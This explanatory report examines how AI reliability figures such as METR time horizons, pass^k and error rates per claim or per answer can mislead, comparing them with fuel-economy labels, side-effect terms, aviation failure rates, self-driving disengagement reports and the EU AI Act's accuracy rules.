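Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Difficulty hardly increased between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take about 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

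In follow-up work, METR found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen than for software and research tasks. A model with a two-hour horizon on software could have a horizon of two or three minutes on a job that involves clicking through an unfamiliar website. For most office workers, which kinds of task METR tested matters more than whether a horizon is 10 hours or 12.

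### Shorter horizons inside the companies

OpenAI and Google also measure how agents perform on their own employees' work. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced that the company had an automated "research intern", which it defines as an AI that people can direct to do clearly specified research, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a success rate.

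In November, OpenAI published a second post under the same title, about where its agents still perform unevenly. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the agents finished 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours. Both statements can be true, since a system that "can" do three-day tasks might succeed at only a small share of them. But a reader of the September announcement would probably expect a success rate above 46% on tasks that take half a day or less.

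Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the companies' internal figures with estimates based on METR's tests. Faisal reports from this analysis that the internal horizons at an 80% success rate are about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam calculates that the METR-based estimates for the same models are 41 times as long as Google's figure, or about 6 hours, and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

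Those ratios depend on what the internal figures are compared with. Naam also estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models available on 1 September, which is 177 times Google's figure, not 41 times. The ratio of 41 is fairer because it compares results for the same models. Both ratios use METR-style horizons that Naam extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models, rather than horizons METR measured directly.

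METR's own research gives reason to expect a shorter horizon on real work. Its test tasks come with clear instructions and a program that can check for success, while an employee may give an agent a vague request and judge the result on quality. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and that their scores dropped substantially under a more holistic assessment. A gap of 33 or 41 times is still surprisingly large, and some of it may come from the choice of tasks. For example, employees may delegate a job because they are stuck on it, and some jobs may be impossible, an objection that Naam's post addresses.

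Internal figures are also hard to use for measuring progress, because people change what they delegate. OpenAI's September post reports that its agents were handling increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often. If employees give a better agent harder three-hour jobs, its success rate on three-hour jobs can stay the same even though the agent has improved. Naam argues that the slow growth of OpenAI's internal horizon between June and October shows slower progress than forecasters expected, but employees delegating harder jobs could explain part of the slow growth.

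Someone who wants to delegate ordinary work should still give the internal figures more weight than METR's, because the internal ones come from jobs that people wanted done. An outside test supports this. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's own capability index.

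### From a 50% horizon to a 99% horizon

Few people would delegate invoices to an agent that fails half the time. A METR author notes that some jobs need a success rate above 98% before automation is worthwhile. To estimate the longest task an agent can complete with a 99% success rate, researchers have to make an assumption about how failures accumulate.

The simplest assumption is a constant hazard rate. In Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, each minute of human working time carries the same chance of failure. One way to get this pattern is a task made of many small steps, where failing any step ruins the whole. The chance of success then halves with every additional 50% horizon:

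chance of success = 0.5^(t/T)

An AI with a 50% horizon of 10 hours has a 50% chance of success on a 10-hour task and a 25% chance on a 20-hour task. Its 99% horizon is 600 minutes × ln(0.99) ÷ ln(0.5), or about 9 minutes. The 99% horizon is about 1/70 of the 50% horizon, and each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, abandoned the constant rate after Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data. Hamilton used a Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter k:

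chance of success = 0.5^((t/T)^k)

A k of 1 gives the constant hazard again, while a lower k means failures are concentrated early. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, usually around 0.6. The table compares the two curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours.

| Quantity | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Declining hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 3 hours 13 minutes | 1 hour 31 minutes |
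| 90% horizon | 1 hour 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 9 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Success on a 20-hour task | 25% | 35% |
| Success on a 50-hour task | 3% | 16% |

With a declining hazard, an agent would succeed more often on long tasks and less often on short ones than it would with a constant hazard. The overnight project described earlier would still usually fail, but its chance of success would be five times higher. At 99% reliability, the agent could handle only jobs that take a person half a minute, such as looking up a phone number.

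METR's published 80% horizons fall between the predictions of the two hazard models. For GPT-5, the constant hazard model predicts 44 minutes and the declining hazard model predicts 21, while METR reports 25. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, they predict 19 and 9 minutes, while METR reports 15. This is a weak test because METR calculates the 50% and 80% horizons from the same fitted curve, but neither hazard model is far off at 80%.

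At 99% there is no such check, and the Weibull curve gives an implausible result for people. Ord reports a k of about 0.37 for METR's human testers, which would give a person with a 50% horizon of 10 hours a 99% horizon of 0.4 seconds. People can do longer tasks than that almost without error. METR's author says its testers often failed for irrelevant reasons, which may have distorted the curve for people. The 30 seconds for AI agents comes from the same kind of extrapolation and deserves similar suspicion.

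Readers may also infer more from the word "hazard" than the data show. The curves compare success on tasks of different lengths and don't show when an agent went wrong within a task. Ord pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant hazard, would produce an overall hazard that seems to decline. GPT-5's results on two-hour tasks fit that explanation, since it always succeeded on some and always failed on others. If the explanation is right, an agent that gets through the first hour without failing is more likely to be working on an easy task, but it hasn't become more dependable with time.

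The choice of curve greatly affects horizon estimates at high reliability. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives a 99% horizon about twenty times as long as the Weibull estimate. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve as the more plausible explanation but calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". That seems right, and the same uncertainty applies to any confident forecast of when agents will reach 99% on a given task. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would reach today's 50% horizon in about 22 months under a constant hazard and 37 months under a Weibull curve with a k of 0.6.

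METR gives several reasons for not publishing 99% horizons. Measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task length. The tasks would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time. Faulty tasks would also have to make up far less than 1% of the suite. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero. A two-parameter curve can't solve this, because it doesn't fit the top of the success curve separately. Improving a model's results on very hard tasks can even lower its calculated 80% horizon.

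Converting a per-task rate into a horizon is equally unreliable. Suppose each of the invented office assistant's tasks would take a person an hour. If the hazard is constant, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 implies a 50% horizon of 693 hours. If k is 0.6, the same rate implies about 54,000 hours, or 27 working years. The developer should not advertise either number, because it knows how the assistant performs on one-hour tasks but has no evidence about year-long ones.

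### Success on every run

A user who repeats a task needs to know how likely the agent is to succeed every time. Researchers write this as pass^k, the chance that k separate runs of the same task all succeed. (This k is unrelated to the shape parameter.) The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that at least one of the k runs succeeds.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs of a task, and a tester wants to know pass^8, the chance that 8 runs all succeed. The standard estimator is the fraction of possible sets of 8 runs, chosen from the 10, in which every run succeeded. There are 45 possible sets and only one contains no failure, so the estimate is 1/45, or about 2%. The more obvious method, calculating 0.8^8, gives about 17%.

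The obvious method treats 0.8 as the agent's true success rate, when it is only the result of ten runs. Chance makes some agents look better than they are and others worse, and raising the result to the eighth power inflates the lucky results more than it shrinks the unlucky ones. If the true rate is 0.8, the right answer is 17%, but this method would average 29% over many repeats of the ten-run experiment. The standard estimator gives 100% after ten successes, 20% after nine, 2% after eight and zero after fewer, which averages to the correct 17%.

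The 2% therefore describes the one task poorly, even though the method is right on average. One more success would raise the estimate to 20%, so it isn't very informative by itself. Testers use it because they average it over many tasks, where the errors cancel out. A user who sees pass^8 for a single task would need more runs to judge the system's reliability on it.

Averaging success rates first and then raising them to a power causes the opposite error, because failures cluster by task. On two-hour tasks, an agent like GPT-5 might always succeed on a third of them, never succeed on another third, and succeed half the time on the rest. Its average success rate would be 50%, and 0.5^8 is 0.4%. But it would complete the first third of the tasks eight times out of eight, so its true pass^8 would be about 33%. Its pass@8 would be about 67%. A company could accurately publish 67%, 50% or 33%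 for this agent, but only the 33% figure measures the share of tasks a user could safely repeat.

### Reliability beyond the success rate

In the study of agents described earlier, Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure reliability separately from ability. They cite an Anthropic survey of over 80,000 people, who named unreliability more often than any other concern about AI. They defined twelve measures in four groups: consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failures, and safety. They tested the 15 models on 165 web and file tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They ran each agent five times on each task, then tested it with reworded instructions, software faults and changes in data formats.

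Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of new models, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than today's leading ones, so the gap between reliability and ability may have changed since.

Consistency between runs was low for all models. The researchers score consistency on each task by doubling the success rate, subtracting 1 and squaring the result. Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because an agent that always fails at a task is predictable, so users need to see accuracy alongside this measure. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

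The agents handled software faults well but often had trouble when someone reworded their instructions. Users expect "end my plan" to get the same result as "cancel my subscription". A published success rate normally comes from one fixed wording of each task, so it may not apply to a user who phrases requests differently.

In the customer-service tests, recent models broke fewer rules, such as the rule to verify a customer's identity. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Knowing this is more useful than an overall score to someone choosing an agent to handle payments.

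Errors in the test also affected the results. Of the customer-service benchmark's original 50 tasks, 24 contained mistakes, including wrong official answers. When Rabanser and colleagues removed these tasks, the agents' accuracy rose significantly and their stated confidence matched their results better. An agent that confidently gives a right answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. The study is also limited because it used one software set-up per benchmark and had an AI model judge the safety violations.

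### Wrong claims and answers that contain one

Companies that publish factual error rates have to decide whether to count claims or whole answers. In OpenAI's August 2025 chart, the two rates for gpt-5-thinking were almost equal, at 4.5% of claims and 4.8% of answers (counting only major errors). This is odd because most answers make several claims, any of which could be wrong.

If claims were wrong independently and all errors counted as major, these figures would fit answers with about one claim each. The older o3 model's rates of 12.7% and 22.0% would fit answers with about two. With ten claims per answer and 4.5% of them wrong, 37% of answers would contain an error. Either the wrong claims were concentrated in a few bad answers, or most were too minor to count. Users would find most answers entirely right in the first case, but small errors scattered across many answers in the second.

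The per-claim rate also depends on how somebody divides an answer into claims. "The bridge opened in 1932 and is 503 metres long" could be one claim or two. A model can also lower its rate by saying more. If an answer has ten claims and one is wrong, its error rate is 10%. Adding ten correct statements that the user didn't need cuts the rate to 5% without fixing the error. The rate per answer would stay the same, so it is harder to improve by padding, but it penalises a model for giving long answers when users need them.

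The error rate per answer suits someone who will forward the whole text unread. Publishing it with the rate per claim, using the same definition of an error for both and giving the average number of claims per answer, would let readers choose the rate that fits their use and see how much errors cluster in the same answers.

### Messages and weekly users

In October 2025, OpenAI reported possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of messages and 0.07% of weekly users. At mid-2025 levels of use, those rates come to about 1.75 million messages and 490,000 people a week, or between three and four such messages per affected person on average. A reader could therefore see the same finding as one message in 10,000, which sounds negligible, as one person in about 1,400, or as nearly half a million people every week, which sounds like a public health problem.

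The count of people is the most useful of these for deciding how many support services ChatGPT's users might need. The rate per message is more useful to engineers building a filter, who need to know how many messages it must pick out. Neither gives the chance that a particular user will show these signs over a year. The yearly share could be anywhere from 0.07%, if the same people showed them every week, to about 3.6%, if different people did each week. OpenAI would have to follow users over time to narrow that range.

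### What headlines keep and leave out

Journalists covering OpenAI's November post chose among several true figures. The Rundown AI put "nearly half" in its headline, for the 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks that the agents finished. The title of Udinmwen (2026), *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, gives the figure for a much easier kind of task. The article's summary gives the 46% and adds that agents fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. Its browser title also gives the 46% and says the agents finished the tasks "without human help".

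These numbers are harder to compare because some are success rates and others are failure rates. As success rates, they are 79%, 46% and 25%. They cover different kinds of work, so none of them is the overall reliability of OpenAI's agents. The 79% is more useful to someone who wants an agent to monitor training runs, and the 25% to someone who wants it to write inference code, so a headline with only one figure can't inform both.

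Articles leave out more when they report time horizons. Faisal's headline mentions the week of human work but not the success rate, without which the horizon has no definite meaning. Newsroom America also omits the success rate, describing the original chart as the length of tasks that models "could successfully complete". Faisal's article also lists the ratios of 33 and 41 in the wrong order, so a reader would match each ratio to the wrong company. That mistake does little harm, but it suggests that these comparisons are hard to follow, even for someone writing about them.

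The evidence that readers misunderstand these figures is second-hand. METR's author often sees the time horizon misinterpreted and believes that many people overstate its precision. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review also described the original chart as often misinterpreted. Neither account shows whether people who misread the figures then trusted an agent more or checked its work less.

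Any claim about the effect on trust is therefore a guess. A headline about a week of work might make people delegate too much, while one about a 75% failure rate might put them off delegating tasks the agent does well. The game-show experiment suggests that the effect would depend on what readers expected, because stating an accuracy of 60% hardly changed the behaviour of people who had already assumed that figure. Programmers who use agents every day may pay little attention to either headline. The headlines would probably matter more to a manager who has never used an agent and is deciding whether to buy one.

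## What happened when regulators fixed the unit for cars, medicines and aircraft

AI developers mostly choose which units to publish. In some older industries, a regulator has chosen the units for everybody, and researchers have had time to study the results. Fuel labels and medicine leaflets are for buyers and patients. Aircraft failure rates and California's figures on self-driving cars are for specialists, although the public has also read the California figures.

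### Miles per gallon

American car buyers compare fuel economy in miles per gallon (mpg), but the fuel a car uses is the distance driven divided by its mpg. Over 10,000 miles, going from 10 to 20 mpg saves 500 gallons, cutting consumption from 1,000 to 500. Going from 25 to 50 mpg saves only 200 gallons, although the rise in mpg is two and a half times as large.

Two researchers at Duke University showed in 2008 that people often misjudge fuel savings when efficiency is given in miles per gallon (mpg). They asked 77 students to rank five car replacements by how much fuel each would save. Sixty per cent ranked them by the gain in mpg, and 1% ranked them by the fuel saved. On average, the students put a change from 34 to 50 mpg first, although a change from 18 to 28 saves twice as much fuel. Another 74 participants said what they would pay for more efficient versions of a 15-mpg car. They undervalued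 the versions that got 19 and 25 mpg and overvalued the one that got 55.

In a third experiment, 171 adults advised a town with 100 cars that got 15 mpg and 100 that got 34, each driven 10,000 miles a year. The town could raise the first group to 19 mpg, saving 14,035 gallons a year, or the second to 44 mpg, saving 6,684. Only 25% of those who saw mpg alone chose the larger saving, compared with 64% of those who also saw gallons per 100 miles. Everyone was told to save as much fuel as possible, so the new unit improved understanding. The experiment didn't test what people buy for themselves.

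The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accepted in 2006 that mpg can mislead, but it didn't add a measure of fuel consumption, gallons per 100 miles, to its label for new cars until model year 2013. According to EPA's *Text Version of the Gasoline Label*, combined mpg is still the most prominent figure. The label also estimates the yearly fuel cost, assuming 15,000 miles of driving, and the saving over five years compared with the average new car.

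The added unit, gallons per 100 miles, may have a drawback. *Sticky issue with numbers fuels gas mileage confusion* (Kosdrosky, 2015) describes experiments in which more than 2,100 people chose between sport utility vehicles. They usually picked the more efficient one when the researchers emphasised mpg, and the less efficient one when they emphasised gallons per 100 miles. The researchers attribute this to the size of the numbers. A car that gets 27 mpg looks much better than one that gets 20, but the same cars use 3.7 and 5.0 gallons per 100 miles, which looks like a small difference. When the researchers switched to gallons per 10,000 miles, roughly a year's driving, people made more efficient choices again. On that scale the two cars use 370 and 500 gallons.

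Gallons per 100 miles and gallons per 10,000 miles are equally good for calculating savings, so the reversal came from how large the difference looked. A regulator who picks the distance therefore influences how much weight buyers give to fuel. Columbia Business School's *Can we design better fuel economy label* describes a related effect, in which people favoured the efficient car more often when they saw two efficiency measures instead of one. Yearly fuel cost and gallons per 100 miles largely repeat the same information, so some buyers may have counted one advantage twice.

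Probably none of this changes purchases much. Allcott and Knittel (2017), in *Are Consumers Poorly Informed about Fuel Economy?*, gave car shoppers personal estimates of the yearly and lifetime fuel costs of the models they were considering, then asked them some months later what they had bought. The information had no significant effect on the average fuel economy of the cars bought by 375 people recruited at Ford dealerships or by 1,489 recruited online. The results rule out, with 90% confidence, average gains above 1.08 mpg at the dealerships and 0.29 mpg online. Just after seeing the costs, online shoppers had leaned slightly towards more efficient cars, but their purchases showed no such shift.

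Allcott and Knittel tested fuel costs, so their result doesn't settle how gallons per 100 miles would affect buyers. Other evidence suggests the effect would be small, though. Allcott (2013), in *The Welfare Effects of Misperceived Product Costs*, found the mpg illusion in a survey of consumers' beliefs about fuel savings, but estimated that it costs buyers less than $4 per new vehicle, so people can badly misread a unit and still buy nearly the same car.

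A developer who advertises an AI's average number of tasks between failures invites the same mistake as mpg. Over 1,000 tasks, moving from 10 to 20 tasks between failures removes 50 failures, while moving from 100 to 200 removes 5. If the invented office assistant improved from 1,000 tasks between failures to 2,000, its user, who gives it 2,500 tasks a year, would see 1.25 fewer failures a year. Improving from 100 to 110 would prevent about 2.3.

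Failures per 10,000 tasks would make this comparison easy. The first improvement cuts failures from 10 to 5, and the second from 100 to 91. Tasks between failures is still useful for deciding how many tasks to allow between checks, much as mpg helps a driver judge how far a tank of petrol will go.

### "Common" and "rare" side effects

In 1998, the European Commission recommended five terms for describing how often a medicine causes a side effect. A "common" side effect, for example, affects between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 people who take the medicine. The terms are based on the share of people affected and specify no time period, so the same scale applies to a week's course of antibiotics and a lifetime of blood-pressure tablets.

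Patients take these words to mean much higher risks than the Commission intended. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) combined ten randomised trials in which people read a short leaflet that gave the risk in words or in numbers. Risk estimates averaged 35 percentage points higher for "common" than for the equivalent number, and 10 points higher for "rare". *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* cites a study of 120 patients taking statins, which lower cholesterol. On average, they took "common" to mean a risk of 34.2% and "rare" to mean 18.0%.

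People who saw numbers gave average estimates of 8.1% and 2.1%. The second is still much too high, since a rare side effect affects at most 0.1% of patients. However, a few very high guesses can raise an average like this. In the trials Büchter and colleagues reviewed, 9% to 50% of people who had just read a number gave the correct probability.

No set of ranges would solve the problem, because patients interpret "common" differently when they read it than when they choose it to describe a frequency. Patients who read "common" think of something like one person in three. But in *Risk communication in clinical trials*, where patients saw a frequency and chose the term that fitted it, 45% chose "common" for a risk of 1 in 200, and only 29% chose "uncommon", the Commission's term. Other words don't seem to work better. Büchter and colleagues mention a study in which patients took "rarely" to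 mean 7.5% and "almost never" to mean 9.9%.

Later European guidance put a number beside each word. Webster, Weinman and Rubin (2017), in *How does the side‐effect information in patient information leaflets influence peoples' side‐effect*, tested these combined descriptions on 1,003 adults in England. Participants imagined taking a new drug, and half rated how likely they were to get dizziness as a side effect, while the rest rated kidney failure.

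| Term | Patients affected | Thought it likely or very likely to happen to them |
|---|---|---|
| Very common | 1 in 10 or more | 51.9% |
| Common | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 45.0% |
| Uncommon | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 8.1% |
| Rare | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 5.8% |
| Very rare | fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 4.1% |

Almost half the participants expected a side effect after reading that it affects "up to 1 in 10" people. The proportion was almost the same whether the side effect was dizziness or kidney failure. The survey had no group that saw numbers alone, so it can't show how much the accompanying word contributed. One trial in the review by Büchter and colleagues did make that comparison, and adding the word seemed to weaken the effect of the number. In *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids*, Bonner, Trevena and colleagues also advise care when combining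 words with numbers.

Exact figures help people more than ranges do. In *Alternative package leaflets improve people's understanding of drug side effects*, readers had to say how many patients get each of four side effects. With the standard leaflet, at most 11% answered correctly for any of them. Depending on the side effect, 68% to 76% answered correctly with a drug facts box, which is a table of figures, and 55% to 93% did with figures in the text.

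These results are about understanding, and there is less evidence on choices. In the trials that measured willingness to take the medicine, people who saw numbers said they were more likely to take it, by 0.9 points on a six-point scale when the side effect was common. But all the trials measured responses straight after people read the leaflet, and all but one used imaginary scenarios. None followed patients to see whether they took their tablets.

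The European terms would also be easy to exploit if an AI developer could choose the unit. The invented assistant's errors are "uncommon" per task (1 in 1,000), "very rare" per decision (1 in 20,000) and "very common" by the share of users who meet at least one in a year (92%).

### Failures per flight hour

American and European regulators certify aircraft systems using a unit that passengers never see, the average probability of a failure per flight hour. They classify failures by their consequences and allow a lower probability for more serious ones. A failure that would significantly add to the crew's workload may occur about once in 100,000 hours. The limit is once in 10 million hours for a failure that could seriously injure or kill a few people on board, and once in a billion hours for one that would probably destroy the aircraft.

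Certifiers based the last figure on past accident rates. Serious accidents used to happen about once in a million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them. Certifiers wanted new designs to do no worse, so they set a limit of one accident from system failures in 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the limit equally among them, which allowed each one once in a billion hours. If an aircraft only just met the limit on all 100, the chance of a catastrophic failure on a ten-hour flight would be 1 in a million.

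Hours suit engineers because many parts fail at a fairly steady rate while running. Engineers can measure these rates for pumps, sensors and computers, then combine them to estimate how often a whole system will fail. They have to estimate because nobody could test an aircraft for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years.

Even in aviation, though, an hourly rate can depend on flight length. Suppose an aircraft has two independent computers, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours, and crashes only if both fail on the same flight. On a one-hour flight, the chance of a crash is 1 in 10 billion. On a ten-hour flight, each computer has a 1-in-10,000 chance of failing, so the chance of a crash is 1 in 100 million, or 1 in a billion per hour. The longer flight is ten times as risky per hour because the second computer has more time to fail after the first. Certifiers therefore ask for an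 average based on the typical flight length for that type of aircraft. For automatic landing systems, they use probabilities per landing.

Aviation certifiers don't assign an hourly failure rate to software. Software errors come from design mistakes, which don't build up with use as wear does, so certifiers require stricter development and testing where an error would do more harm. A developer who promised that an AI model would fail less than once in a billion hours would be using a number that aviation doesn't apply even to ordinary software.

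Flying has become much safer since certifiers adopted these limits. Better engines, navigation, training and accident investigation all contributed, so we can't tell from the safety record how much the unit helped. The unit did give engineers and certifiers a shared allowance to divide among an aircraft's systems.

### Comparing planes, trains and cars

The hourly limits apply to aircraft systems. Travellers who want to compare planes with cars need death rates, and the ranking depends on the unit. British government figures from the 1990s give these deaths per billion kilometres, hours and trips:

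| Mode | Per billion km | Per billion hours | Per billion trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air | 0.05 | 31 | 117 |
| Bus | 0.4 | 11 | 4 |
| Rail | 0.6 | 30 | 20 |
| Car | 3.1 | 130 | 40 |
| Walking | 54 | 220 | 40 |

Flying is about 60 times safer than driving per kilometre and four times safer per hour, but almost three times as dangerous per trip because flights are much longer. The figures imply that the average flight covered about 2,300 kilometres and the average car trip 13 kilometres. Trip length also explains why walking and driving are equally risky per trip, since the average walk was well under a kilometre.

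Someone deciding whether to fly or drive to a city will cover about the same distance either way, so the rate per kilometre is the best guide, although it understates the risk of short flights because much of the danger is in taking off and landing. Someone deciding between a holiday abroad and a day at a nearby beach is comparing whole trips and should use the rate per trip. The rates are old, and air deaths are so rare that one crash can change the rate for flying a lot, but changing the unit would have a similar effect with newer data.

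Comparisons of AI systems have the same problem. An agent that takes on day-long projects will usually fail more often per task than a chatbot that answers single questions, just as a flight is riskier per trip than a drive to the shops, but that doesn't make the chatbot a safer choice for a day-long project.

### Disengagements per mile

Self-driving cars are the closest of these cases to AI assistants. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has required yearly reports on test drives since 2014, according to its *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). Companies had to report the miles driven and the circumstances of each disengagement. Dividing miles by disengagements gives a rate that looks like a safety score, as the earlier comparison of Waymo and Zoox showed. The DMV wanted the reports so it could learn about each company's testing,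 and says it didn't design them for comparing companies.

Companies used the disengagement rate when it suited them. Waymo (2019) announced that its rate had halved in a year, from 0.18 to 0.09 per 1,000 miles. It said a lower rate "shows that our cars are getting better", though it also called for a wider range of data. A year later, Claims Journal (2020) reported that Waymo now said the metric "does not provide relevant insights" into its cars' abilities. Waymo's result had improved again, from 11,017 to 13,219 miles between disengagements, so the company wasn't hiding a bad one.

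The objections had substance, because city streets produce more disengagements than motorways and companies differed in what they counted. Kyle Vogt, then chief technology officer of the self-driving company Cruise, said that drivers sometimes took over out of courtesy to other road users. In Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*, he also complains that the metric encourages companies to test in easier places. Chris Urmson, who ran the self-driving company Aurora, told Claims Journal that measuring the rate puts pressure on test drivers, who may hesitate to switch the system on at a difficult moment. Testing in easier places or avoiding difficult moments would improve the published figure even if the car stayed the same.

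A small amount of driving could also produce a perfect score. Tesla reported a single 12-mile autonomous journey in California in 2019, with no disengagements. If disengagements occur at random, the rule of three implies that 12 clean miles can't rule out a rate of one every 4 miles.

Critics kept ranking companies anyway. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* used the reports for 2025 to argue against a planned robotaxi service. Its headline claimed that Nuro's cars couldn't go 700 miles without a person stepping in. The last column of the table below converts its figures into a rate.

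| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | Disengagements per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 | 1,549 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 | 52 |
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 | 16 |

The headline presents an average as a limit. If disengagements happen at random and average one every 646 miles, about a third of the stretches between them are longer than 700 miles. The table can also create the mpg illusion. In miles per disengagement, Zoox's lead over Waymo is more than twice Waymo's lead over Nuro. In disengagements per million miles, Zoox's lead is much the smaller of the two, since it has 36 fewer than Waymo, while Waymo has almost 1,500 fewer than Nuro.

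California has dropped its requirement for disengagement reports. The California DMV announced the new rules on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), with some parts taking effect later. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the agency explains that the reports gave no meaningful insight into safety because they included precautionary and routine interventions.

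The old definition was narrower than that explanation suggests. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) records that a disengagement meant a detected failure of the technology or a takeover required for safety. Companies therefore had to judge whether each precautionary takeover had been necessary, so they could count similar events differently.

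Under the new rules, companies still report miles driven, so a rate per mile can still be calculated, but they report other events instead of disengagements. These are system failures that made a test driver take over, hard braking during tests, and "immobilizations", in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and needs a person to drive or retrieve it. Companies must also report all of these except hard braking for cars in commercial service, which never had to report disengagements. That exemption left a large gap, since Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025, far more than its test reports covered.

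Reports of immobilizations must include details that a rate leaves out, such as how many minutes the car was stuck, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of the company's cars stopped at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights and left Waymo cars stopped in the road. A rate per mile would spread those stops over millions of uneventful miles and would not show that the city had to deal with them all on the same day.

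## What AI rules require now, and whether they should prescribe a unit

California's regulator decides which events self-driving companies must count, but developers of most other AI products decide this themselves and also choose the unit. The European Union's AI Act will require some of them to state how accurate their systems are. In the United States, published reliability figures mostly fall under general laws against misleading customers. Texas used such a law in 2024 against a company that advertised an error rate below 1 in 100,000.

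### Accuracy under the EU AI Act

The Act's accuracy duties cover only "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of how they are used in fields such as education or law enforcement, and others because they are part of products, such as medical scanners, that an outside body must assess before sale. The duties would almost certainly not apply to the invented office assistant, but they would apply to a version that marked school exams.

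The duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy", and the provider must declare that level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* adds that the instructions must give the accuracy that "can be expected", any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it and, where appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups of people. These instructions are for "deployers", the organisations that use the system, such as a hospital or a school. Article 13 doesn't require anyone to pass them on to patients or pupils.

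The provider chooses the metrics and, under the European Commission's *Annex IV*, must explain in the technical documentation why they are appropriate for the system. Article 13 doesn't list this explanation among the contents of the instructions, so a hospital could learn that a supplier counted errors per image without learning why it didn't count them per patient.

The choice of unit can matter a lot. Suppose an app for detecting skin cancer wrongly flags 1% of harmless moles. If its errors are independent, a patient with 30 harmless moles has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. The provider could declare either figure.

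Prescribing a unit would leave other choices open. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses a skin cancer app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8%. If 1 mole in 500 is cancerous, an app that calls every mole harmless is also 99.8% accurate. Requiring accuracy to be stated per mole wouldn't prevent such an app from scoring this well. Deciding how many false alarms are worth one extra cancer found is partly a moral judgement.

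A complete reliability figure includes a definition of failure, its severity, the unit, the reference class and the period. Article 13 covers the reference class best, because it includes the circumstances that affect accuracy and the groups for whom accuracy differs. The provider must also state the system's expected lifetime and any planned changes to its performance. A metric normally implies a unit and a definition of failure, so a provider that describes its metric properly will disclose both. But the article doesn't require providers to disclose the severity of errors in ordinary use or the number of tasks a typical customer gives the system. Readers would need that number to work out a yearly figure.

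If these rules applied to the office assistant, the clause on circumstances might help its users more than the accuracy figure. A provider that knew about the failures on payments to new suppliers would have to disclose them, and users could then check only those payments.

### Later dates and an unfinished standard

None of these duties binds providers yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Leaseurope, a leasing industry body, reports that the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for systems embedded in products from 2 August 2028.

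The Act leaves technical detail to European standards. A company that follows an officially listed standard is presumed to comply with the law, though it may show compliance in other ways. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists accuracy as one of ten areas in which the Commission has asked for standards.

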